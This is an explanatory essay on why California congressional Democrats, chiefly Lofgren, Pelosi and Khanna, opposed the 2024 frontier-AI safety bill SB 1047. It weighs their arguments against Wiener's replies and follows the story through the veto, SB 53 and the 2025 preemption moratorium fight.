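# California congressional Democrats' opposition to SB 1047: Lofgren, Pelosi and Khanna

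## The bill and how members of Congress came to oppose it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to require companies that build such models to test whether they could cause catastrophes, and to take precautions if the tests showed a need. Both houses of the state Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then, nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives had publicly opposed it. Eight signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto it, and the ninth, Nancy Pelosi, issued her own statement.

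### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to "covered models". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation, so a model that was cheap enough to train would have stayed outside the bill however much computing it used. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive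 order on AI and exceeded the computing used to train the models of the time, so Wiener and his critics were arguing about the next generation of models.

The bill used the term "critical harm" for the damage Wiener wanted to prevent. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. In every case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

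Under the bill, before training a model, developers had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test for critical harm. They also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for such things as trade secrets. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, such as theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters), to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

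"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of others building similar models. Developers would not have needed a license or the state's prior approval, which Wiener (2024) stressed in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* when he defended the bill as modest.

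Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy or derivative of it that the developer controlled. The developer had no duty to be able to switch off a copy on somebody else's machines. This limit matters a good deal for open-weight models (the letters of 2024 call them "open source"), because anyone can download and run them. Separately, operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

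The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for civil penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

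Even Lofgren approved of two other parts of the bill. The first protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, nor punish them for it, and it had to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. The second part proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, to give researchers and startups access to computing power. The bill would only have set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, and only if a later state budget funded it.

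### The letters before the amendments

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI. On August 7, 2024, she sent Wiener a letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. "I rarely contact the California Legislature," she wrote, but she felt obliged to speak because the bill had moved faster than she had expected. She objected that the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on, that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers, and that it would hurt open-weight models and California's economy. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions, and asked the Legislature to set the rest aside for further study.

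Wiener replied on August 11 that the letter was the first he had heard of her concerns and that he found the remark about speed puzzling. He had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill six months before her letter, and it had since passed five committees and one floor vote. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* confirms that the bill was introduced on February 7 and passed the Senate on May 21. Lofgren raised her objections late in the process, but the timing has no bearing on their merits.

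Ro Khanna, whose district lies in Silicon Valley, followed with a statement on the bill on August 13. He saw a need for legislation and appreciated Wiener's intention, but feared that the bill "as currently written would be ineffective" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, cited his statement and Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom about the bill.

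Eight members of Congress sent Newsom a joint letter on Thursday, August 15, urging him to veto the bill if it reached him. The Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), listed the signers: Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo of Menlo Park, Scott Peters of San Diego, Tony Cárdenas of Pacoima, Ami Bera of Elk Grove, Nanette Barragán of San Pedro and Lou Correa of Santa Ana. Only Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo came from Silicon Valley.

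Members of Congress have no vote on state bills. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Government Technology, quotes the signers' admission that it was "somewhat unusual for us" to comment on one. Pelosi had done so before, in September 2018, when she joined Wiener at a press conference for his net neutrality bill, which was written to bar internet providers from favoring some traffic. *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018), published by her office, records her praise for "his great leadership". The 2024 request was new because a group of House Democrats was asking a Democratic governor to veto a Democratic bill.

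### The amendments of mid-August

On the same Thursday, an Assembly committee passed the bill with amendments from Wiener, several of which Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had suggested. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, went through the changes one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

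The first eliminated a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, to which developers would have sent their safety documents. Its main tasks (updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors) went to the existing Government Operations Agency. A supervisory Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members to nine, including one from the open-source community. Developers would instead send their documents to the attorney general and publish redacted versions.

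Another change narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. In a July letter to Buffy Wicks, a Democratic Assembly member from Oakland, Anthropic had proposed that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of on enforcement before harm. Wiener partly adopted the proposal. The state could now seek civil penalties from a developer for violating its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop, under the usual rules for such orders.

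Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury. Earlier versions had required developers to certify their compliance under that penalty, and opponents such as Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had cited it to argue that the bill could send developers to jail. Under the new version, developers would submit a "statement of compliance" instead, and the bill created no new criminal liability.

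The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning became permanent, and no agency could lower it. Anyone who spent less than that on adapting a covered model would have no obligations under the bill. Earlier fine-tuning by other people would not count toward the threshold. This mattered for open-weight models because someone who downloads one may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done.

The amendments also changed the wording of developers' central duty, from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care". Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments looked "more about optics than substance". That seems too harsh for the cuts to enforcement, which removed a regulator and most of the state's power to fine a developer before anything went wrong. It describes the core of the bill more fairly, because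 developers of covered models still had to test them, guard against critical harm and keep dangerous ones off the market.

### After the amendments

Lofgren's first letter, Khanna's statement and the joint letter from eight members all concerned the bill before it was amended. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) confirmed this for the joint letter, which they said preceded the committee's vote. The amendments had little to do with what Lofgren had written. Her August 7 letter does not complain about a new agency or perjury, as Anthropic and startup investors did. The fine-tuning threshold was relevant to her worry about open-weight models, as was a clarification that a developer would be responsible for someone else's misuse only if its model had materially enabled the harm. No amendment could have resolved her main objection, that the science was not ready.

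Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and had led the House Democrats for two decades, issued her statement on August 16, the day after the committee vote. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*, and cited the concerns of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the amended version August 19, so the legislature had not yet published the new wording when she spoke, although summaries were circulating. Anthropic, asked about the amendments on August 15, had said it would wait to review the language.

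The fullest response to the amended bill came on August 19, in a letter from Lofgren and Eshoo to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly. They acknowledged "great improvements" and welcomed the new duty to publish safety documents. They repeated Lofgren's support for the whistleblower provisions and for CalCompute, though they wondered how CalCompute would be funded. They did not repeat the "kill switch" objection of August 7 in the letter itself. They still asked the Legislature not to approve the bill, which they thought contrary to the national interest "even as amended". They enclosed a memo on the amendments by the Science Committee's Democratic staff. The other six signers of the joint letter did not sign this one, so the joint letter is evidence only of what those six thought of the bill before Wiener changed it.

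Rivas still voted for the bill. The Assembly passed it on August 28, but sources report different counts. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* gave 41–9, while Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The final tally was 48–16, and the roll call on FastDemocracy lists Rivas among the 48 ayes. The counts probably differ because Assembly members may add or change their votes after the clerk has announced a result. The Senate agreed to the amended bill the next day by 30–9, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

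On the day of the Senate's vote, Pelosi repeated her criticism on the San Francisco public radio station KQED and denied that it was related to a possible contest for her House seat. The bill reached Newsom on September 9. He vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline, partly because he said it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use. Lofgren commended him the same day. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she called for rules based on empirical data and said the issue should be handled at the federal level.

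## Their objections: immature safety science, open models and California's economy

After the veto, Lofgren called for "empirical data," returning to the first argument of her August 7 letter. She thought nobody yet knew how to measure whether an AI model was dangerous, so a law that punished developers for releasing dangerous models had little basis. Several of her other objections depend on this argument.

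### Whether the tests were good enough

In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill as "significantly underdeveloped". She wrote that developers had no standardized test to determine with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on that question. Firms would also have to "adhere to voluntary guidance" that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, had not yet produced. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* reported that the eight signers of the August 15 letter agreed that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy". On August 19 Lofgren and Eshoo, citing fifteen committee hearings on AI risks since 2019, called AI safety "fundamentally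 an unsolved technical challenge" and added that researchers disagreed even about its definitions.

Wiener answered the point about NIST in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, noting that NIST had published a detailed draft in July 2024 on managing the misuse of powerful models. The largest developers had also promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would test their models. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote that the bill required only reasonable care and did not make NIST's guidance compulsory.

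Wiener and Gandhi were right about the wording. The California Legislature's final text requires developers to "consider" guidance from NIST and similar bodies. An earlier draft required them to "implement all covered guidance", but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, shows that line struck out seven weeks before Lofgren wrote. She may have been working from the old version. Meta had similarly told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Even after the August amendments, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed "adherence to NIST safety standards" as an element of reasonable care.

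Correcting the mistake about NIST does not settle the objection, though. Without agreed tests, a developer cannot know in advance whether a court will find its care reasonable. Supporters replied in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that developers already face this uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. This is a good answer for penalties, because courts often have to judge care in new fields, and under the bill they would have compared a developer's precautions with its competitors'. It is a weaker answer for the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a developer would have had to apply that ban itself, before release, with whatever tests it had.

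Lofgren was right that the science was immature, and Wiener also described the field as "still evolving". He drew the opposite conclusion, warning her that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures may turn out to be useless and that waiting may leave society unprepared. Whether acting early or waiting is worse depends on how likely the catastrophes are, and the two sides disagreed sharply about that.

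### Catastrophes and present harms

Lofgren thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and ignored the demonstrable risks of misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. Lofgren and Eshoo later gave scams and nonconsensual pornography as examples of misuse that was already happening.

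Wiener thought the complaint about neglect came from a difference in procedure. Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large bill, while California's Legislature considers them separately. The Legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material and watermarks for AI-generated content, and said some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed these. Gandhi readily conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation, and wanted laws on those risks as well as the ones it covered.

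Wiener's argument is stronger, at least on deepfakes and misinformation. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to Tony Samp, a DLA Piper lawyer who spoke to Roll Call. Wiener's list of bills was weaker on other issues. The closest it came to addressing discrimination was AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools but did not become law. No bill on the list dealt with job losses or the environment. But those gaps were hardly a reason to reject SB 1047, since the legislature could address them by passing more bills.

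Newsom nevertheless drew much the same contrast. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase also found in Lofgren's first letter. The phrase is common, so he may not have taken it from her.

The objection was also about evidence. Wiener said he was concerned about new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons risks in their models, and cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Gandhi mentioned a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, into a rudimentary hacking system.

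In August 2024 this evidence was mostly about where the technology was heading. The Assembly committee's staff, who favored the bill, thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Lofgren's description of the evidence was fair for the models available then, but the bill would have applied to models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power.

Those models now exist, and Anthropic's findings about its own have strengthened Wiener's case. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do much of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations.

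Neither case was a critical harm as the bill defined it, and a company's precautions do not prove that its model could help kill thousands of people. But Anthropic restricted its own model because it could no longer rule out such a capability. "Hypothetical" no longer describes the risk well, even though the catastrophe has not happened.

### Open-weight models

Lofgren argued that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies give them away. She said developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for strangers' misuse. The shutdown requirement worried her even more, since no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. She also cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict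 them yet. The eight added that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", and that trying to do so could violate users' privacy.

She was wrong about the shutdown requirement. Wiener told her that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and the committee's staff had already assured open-source developers in June that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Her alarm was partly understandable, because the June definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. The final text added "controlled by a developer". With or without SB 1047, an entrepreneur who rents a model on its developer's servers can lose access to it overnight.

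Her point about liability was much stronger. Gandhi replied that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for it. That rule covers expensive modifications, but cheap ones are the greater worry. In June the committee's staff made a rough comparison. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could start to change a model's behavior. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that an original developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others can alter with so little data.

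Wiener's later amendments softened the standard to reasonable care but kept the duty. Before training a covered model, a developer had to plan tests that accounted for what others might do to it, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of the model did not cause critical harm. Read literally, the definition of a derivative covered some copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but left out those that cost less. A court might have had to resolve this, but the duty to test for dangerous modifications did not depend on the definition.

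The bill would have burdened open models more than Wiener's reply to Lofgren suggests. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot fix a problem it discovers later, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It would therefore have needed more confidence before release.

SB 1047 would not necessarily have ended open releases. Its duties applied only to very expensive models, and it did not count harms from publicly available information. A developer would not have broken the law merely because somebody misused its model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had run the proper safety tests might still be liable for another party's changes. Under the bill's final wording, that developer would have had a good defense. Wiener did intend developers to keep a model's weights private if the model made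 it much easier to build a weapon. Lofgren allowed that the dangers of some open models might justify such a precaution, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Here too, much of her case depended on the evidence available in 2024.

Lofgren and Eshoo also worried about competition. They argued that if open models became scarce, small firms would depend on a few large ones, and that a law applying only to those large firms would give them every reason to influence the regulators. The first concern is plausible if one accepts that open releases would have declined. Their suggested remedy is harder to follow, because they wanted "pathways for small firms to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms", and the bill exempted small firms from those requirements altogether.

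### Weapons and the reach of a state law

Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote that robust controls on many of these tools already existed and that more were under consideration. California's rules would accomplish little by comparison, they argued, because Californians could download a model released by a developer in another state.

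Wiener's letter predated this argument and Gandhi did not address it, but it deserved an answer. Someone with perfect instructions for a weapon still needs materials and equipment, and controls on those work wherever the instructions came from. However, a country can have these controls and regulate AI models too, and physical controls do nothing about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

The point about other states was wrong about American companies. The bill's definition of a developer does not mention location, and Wiener understood the law to apply to anyone who did business in California. A company with customers there could not have avoided the law by releasing its model from Texas.

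The two members' argument was stronger on foreign developers, and later events have supported it. In 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was using Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. California could do little to make a Chinese laboratory with no business in the state test its models, and SB 1047 put no duties on people who merely downloaded them, so strict rules for American developers would not have affected the supply of such models. Congress, however, would have much the same difficulty with a laboratory that did no business in the United States.

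### Whether companies would leave

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Meta, which had recently decided to keep its advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) out of Europe because of its rules. The eight Democrats warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the United States led China in AI and could lose that lead if rules damaged innovation.

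Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who did not expect reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden to drive Silicon Valley away. Both stressed that a company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters, since the bill would still apply as long as the company did business in the state.

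On Wiener's reading, any company doing business in California would have owed the same duties, so reincorporating elsewhere would not have avoided them. Lofgren's example was different, because Meta had stayed in Europe and held back a product. On Wiener's reading that would not have worked either, since the duties would have covered a model released only outside California. It is uncertain whether courts would have accepted applying the bill so broadly. If they had, a cautious company's remaining option would have been to release its models later, or in a more closed form, everywhere. That would have been a real drawback, though a different one from the exodus Lofgren described.

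The last year has not tested her warning, because SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, is a much lighter law. It took effect in January 2026, and the leading developers are still in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the law to a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no shutdown requirement, no annual outside audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Lofgren and Eshoo objected to these heavier duties, not to publication, and no developer has yet had to decide whether to stay in California under them.

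### Khanna, Pelosi and the parts they would have kept

Khanna's statement of August 13 was friendlier to regulation than Lofgren's letter. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation, according to the text reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. But he doubted that this bill would work, and feared that it would punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" and hurt innovation. He proposed starting with clear labels on AI-generated products, then strengthening privacy law to make misinformation harder to target, and using antitrust law so that people did not depend on one or two platforms for information.

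Khanna did not explain how the bill would punish small businesses, and its thresholds make it hard to see how it could have done so directly. It might have hurt them indirectly by reducing the number of open models, but that was Lofgren's argument. The labels and privacy rules he proposed may well reduce deception, and the Legislature was already considering bills on watermarks and chatbot disclosure. But none of his three proposals would stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid.

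Pelosi relied on the judgment of others. She said many in Congress shared her view that the bill was "ill informed", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She wanted California to lead in a way that protected consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought the bill "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She referred people to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, for a better path. Li had opposed the bill in an op-ed and on stage at the university, as Government Technology reported. Pelosi's appeal to Li could not settle much, because Gandhi could point to supporters of similar standing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

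Pelosi also wanted legislation that favored small entrepreneurs and academia over large technology companies, according to *Pelosi Pushes Back on California's AI Regulation Bill Amid Ongoing Debate*. SB 1047's CalCompute cluster had that purpose, and the eight had said they supported it.

Lofgren and Eshoo cited "recent reporting" as one reason for supporting the whistleblower protections, referring to a July 2024 Washington Post story in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of illegally barring staff from raising safety risks with regulators. They welcomed the public reporting that the amendments added because it would show more about frontier models "and their true risks". The reporting requirement fits their main objection better than anything else in the bill, since published safety documents would have supplied some of the evidence they found missing.

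After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Pelosi and to members who had asked for the veto, urging them to lead in Congress on the provisions they had said they supported. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* lists whistleblower protections first.

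## Whether Congress or California should regulate frontier AI

ARI's request touched on another of the members' arguments, that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). This is a separate question from whether SB 1047 was a good bill, since someone could support its contents and still want them in a federal law instead.

### Preemption and deference

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also pass a statute that displaces state law on a whole subject. Lawyers call both of these federal preemption. Congress can also take the milder course of setting a national minimum that states may exceed. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, explained these options to a House subcommittee in September 2025, according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI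 at a Crossroads* (2025).

Federal law did not preempt SB 1047 in 2024, because Congress had set no safety rules for frontier models. Lofgren and Eshoo made a political argument that California should hold back, and did not claim that federal law required it to.

Lofgren and Eshoo made their fullest case for federal regulation in an August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They wrote that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's laws from preemption, including its privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act. At other times, they wrote, "the federal interest is substantial" and state legislatures should defer to federal efforts, and they thought SB 1047 was such a case. They argued that AI's reach was international as well as national, so the federal government would have to negotiate rules with other countries and check that those countries followed them. They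 repeated their worry about America's lead over China, and added that Congress was working on its own approach, which had to promote innovation as well as prevent harm.

The points about China and innovation have little bearing on who should regulate, because a clumsy federal law could damage American companies as badly as a clumsy California one. The point about international agreements is true, since California cannot negotiate treaties, but a state testing requirement for models would not have stopped the federal government from negotiating them.

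The better argument for leaving frontier AI to Congress is that state rules would have national reach. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, developed this argument at the 2025 hearing. A company does not train a separate model for each state, he said, so a state that regulates training changes what people get everywhere. He would leave states free to regulate how schools or hospitals use AI, because those effects stay within their borders. SB 1047 dealt with how companies built and released models, which under his distinction states should not regulate.

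The same argument would apply to privacy law, since large internet companies also serve the whole country and Congress had not passed a general privacy statute when California passed its own. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended that law against preemption, and they did not explain in their letter why AI was different. Lofgren came closer at the 2025 hearing, where she said that Wiener's bill had "overreached in the national security effort". Defense against foreign weapons programs and hackers is more clearly a federal responsibility than consumer privacy is. But states have long had their own laws on dangerous products and negligence, and SB 1047 was partly a bill of that kind.

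It is less clear how many of the other members shared the argument. In her first letter, on August 7, Lofgren asked only for further study. Lofgren and Eshoo later recalled that the eight signers of the August 15 joint letter had urged federal rules on the physical tools needed to build weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a letter reminding members that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as an alternative to California's going ahead. So the eight seem to have preferred federal action, but clear evidence of the stronger view, that the state should defer on principle, comes from only two of them.

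Khanna's own statement, in the text that Opportunity Now reprinted, did not mention Congress or say which legislature should pass the measures he proposed.

Pelosi came closer to arguing that California should defer to Congress. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024) begins with the work already under way in Washington, including a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. Its review was "coming down to if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate". By her account, then, Congress had not yet decided whether to legislate.

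### The replies from Wiener and Encode Justice

Wiener had answered this argument before Lofgren made it, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He told her that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". It had not legislated on data privacy, net neutrality or the harms of social media, so California had acted on all three. He admired her efforts "in the face of massive institutional headwinds", but did not think the state could wait for them to succeed.

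The line about floppy disks was an exaggeration if one counts laws that organize research, such as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Lofgren and Eshoo helped write. It was much closer to the truth for laws that impose duties on technology companies.

Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice, argued that if the members thought a state law was inappropriate, they could write a federal law on the same risks, which would override California's. He was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress were trying to obstruct a state that was ready to act.

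This is a strong reply because Congress could replace a California law if it later found a better approach, whereas if California deferred and Congress did nothing, there would be no law. One weakness is that a Congress too divided to pass an AI law might also be too divided to override a bad one from California, and companies would by then have built their procedures around the state law. But California's legislature could still have amended the law, as it had already amended the bill several times.

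### What Newsom accepted and rejected

Newsom (2024) agreed with the members about the need for evidence but not about whether California should defer to Congress. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and said he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, as a body developing guidance in the right way. Lofgren had been making similar arguments in writing since August 7.

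But he also disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted," with enforceable consequences for bad actors.

He made two complaints about the bill's scope, neither of which implies that Congress should write the law. He feared that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, which suggests a law that covers more developers. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting, which suggests a law that regulates how AI is used.

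Lofgren nevertheless took the veto as support for her side. "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance," she said that day in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats. Wiener, who did not expect Congress to act, told Roll Call that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which he blamed partly on "Congress's continuing paralysis".

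### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute.

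Under SB 1047, a court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it. Wiener's office said on the California State Senate website that SB 53 codifies "voluntary commitments" that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Wiener had defended SB 1047 in similar terms, but the description fits SB 53 better because no company had promised to let a court judge its care or to pay for an annual outside audit.

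SB 53 keeps what Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in SB 1047 (whistleblower protection, CalCompute and public reporting) and drops most of what they had opposed. Frazier, who wanted Congress to regulate AI development, still called SB 53 "the least bad option" he had seen from a state and approved of its whistleblower protections. Lou Correa, one of the eight signers of the 2024 letter, had asked him about the law. Correa told the hearing that the debate over local or federal control mattered less than that "we just can't move on this stuff at the Federal level". Wiener had told Lofgren much the same thing thirteen months earlier.

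### The fight over the moratorium

In May 2025, while Wiener was writing SB 53, House Republicans passed H.R. 1, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them. When Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked Richards whether there was any precedent for that, Richards could not think of one.

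Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, led a group of California members in objecting to the ban in a June 5 letter to Senate leaders (Office of Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). The group wrote that the ban extended to "automated decision making systems", which arguably covered any computer processing, and would have stopped states from setting special conditions for the AI their own schools and agencies bought. They also rejected the premise that safeguards would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Matsui's announcement doesn't name the other signers, so it doesn't show where Lofgren, Pelosi or Khanna stood.

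The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In November its supporters tried again through the annual defense authorization bill, while President Trump prepared an executive order with a similar aim. On November 26 Matsui and dozens of other House Democrats wrote to House and Senate leaders to oppose both plans. The letter, published by the Office of Doris Matsui (2025), describes SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers. Pelosi, Khanna and Ami Bera signed the letter. All three had opposed SB 1047, partly because they expected it to hurt innovation.

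Four other signers of the 2024 letter were still in Congress but did not sign this one: Lofgren, Correa, Scott Peters and Nanette Barragán. A missing signature is poor evidence of disagreement, since members skip letters for many reasons. Lofgren had already given her view at the September hearing, where she told her colleagues that proposals to "simply preempt while we have nothing put together now are problematic". She said that some matters belonged to the states and others to the federal government, and that she still thought SB 1047 had gone too far.

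In 2024, she had relied on federal work by the House task force and NIST. She now said that the task force had made its recommendations but the new Congress had not re-established it, and that the Trump administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" NIST, which she had expected to develop the missing tests. She wanted the task force back so that Congress could finish the work.

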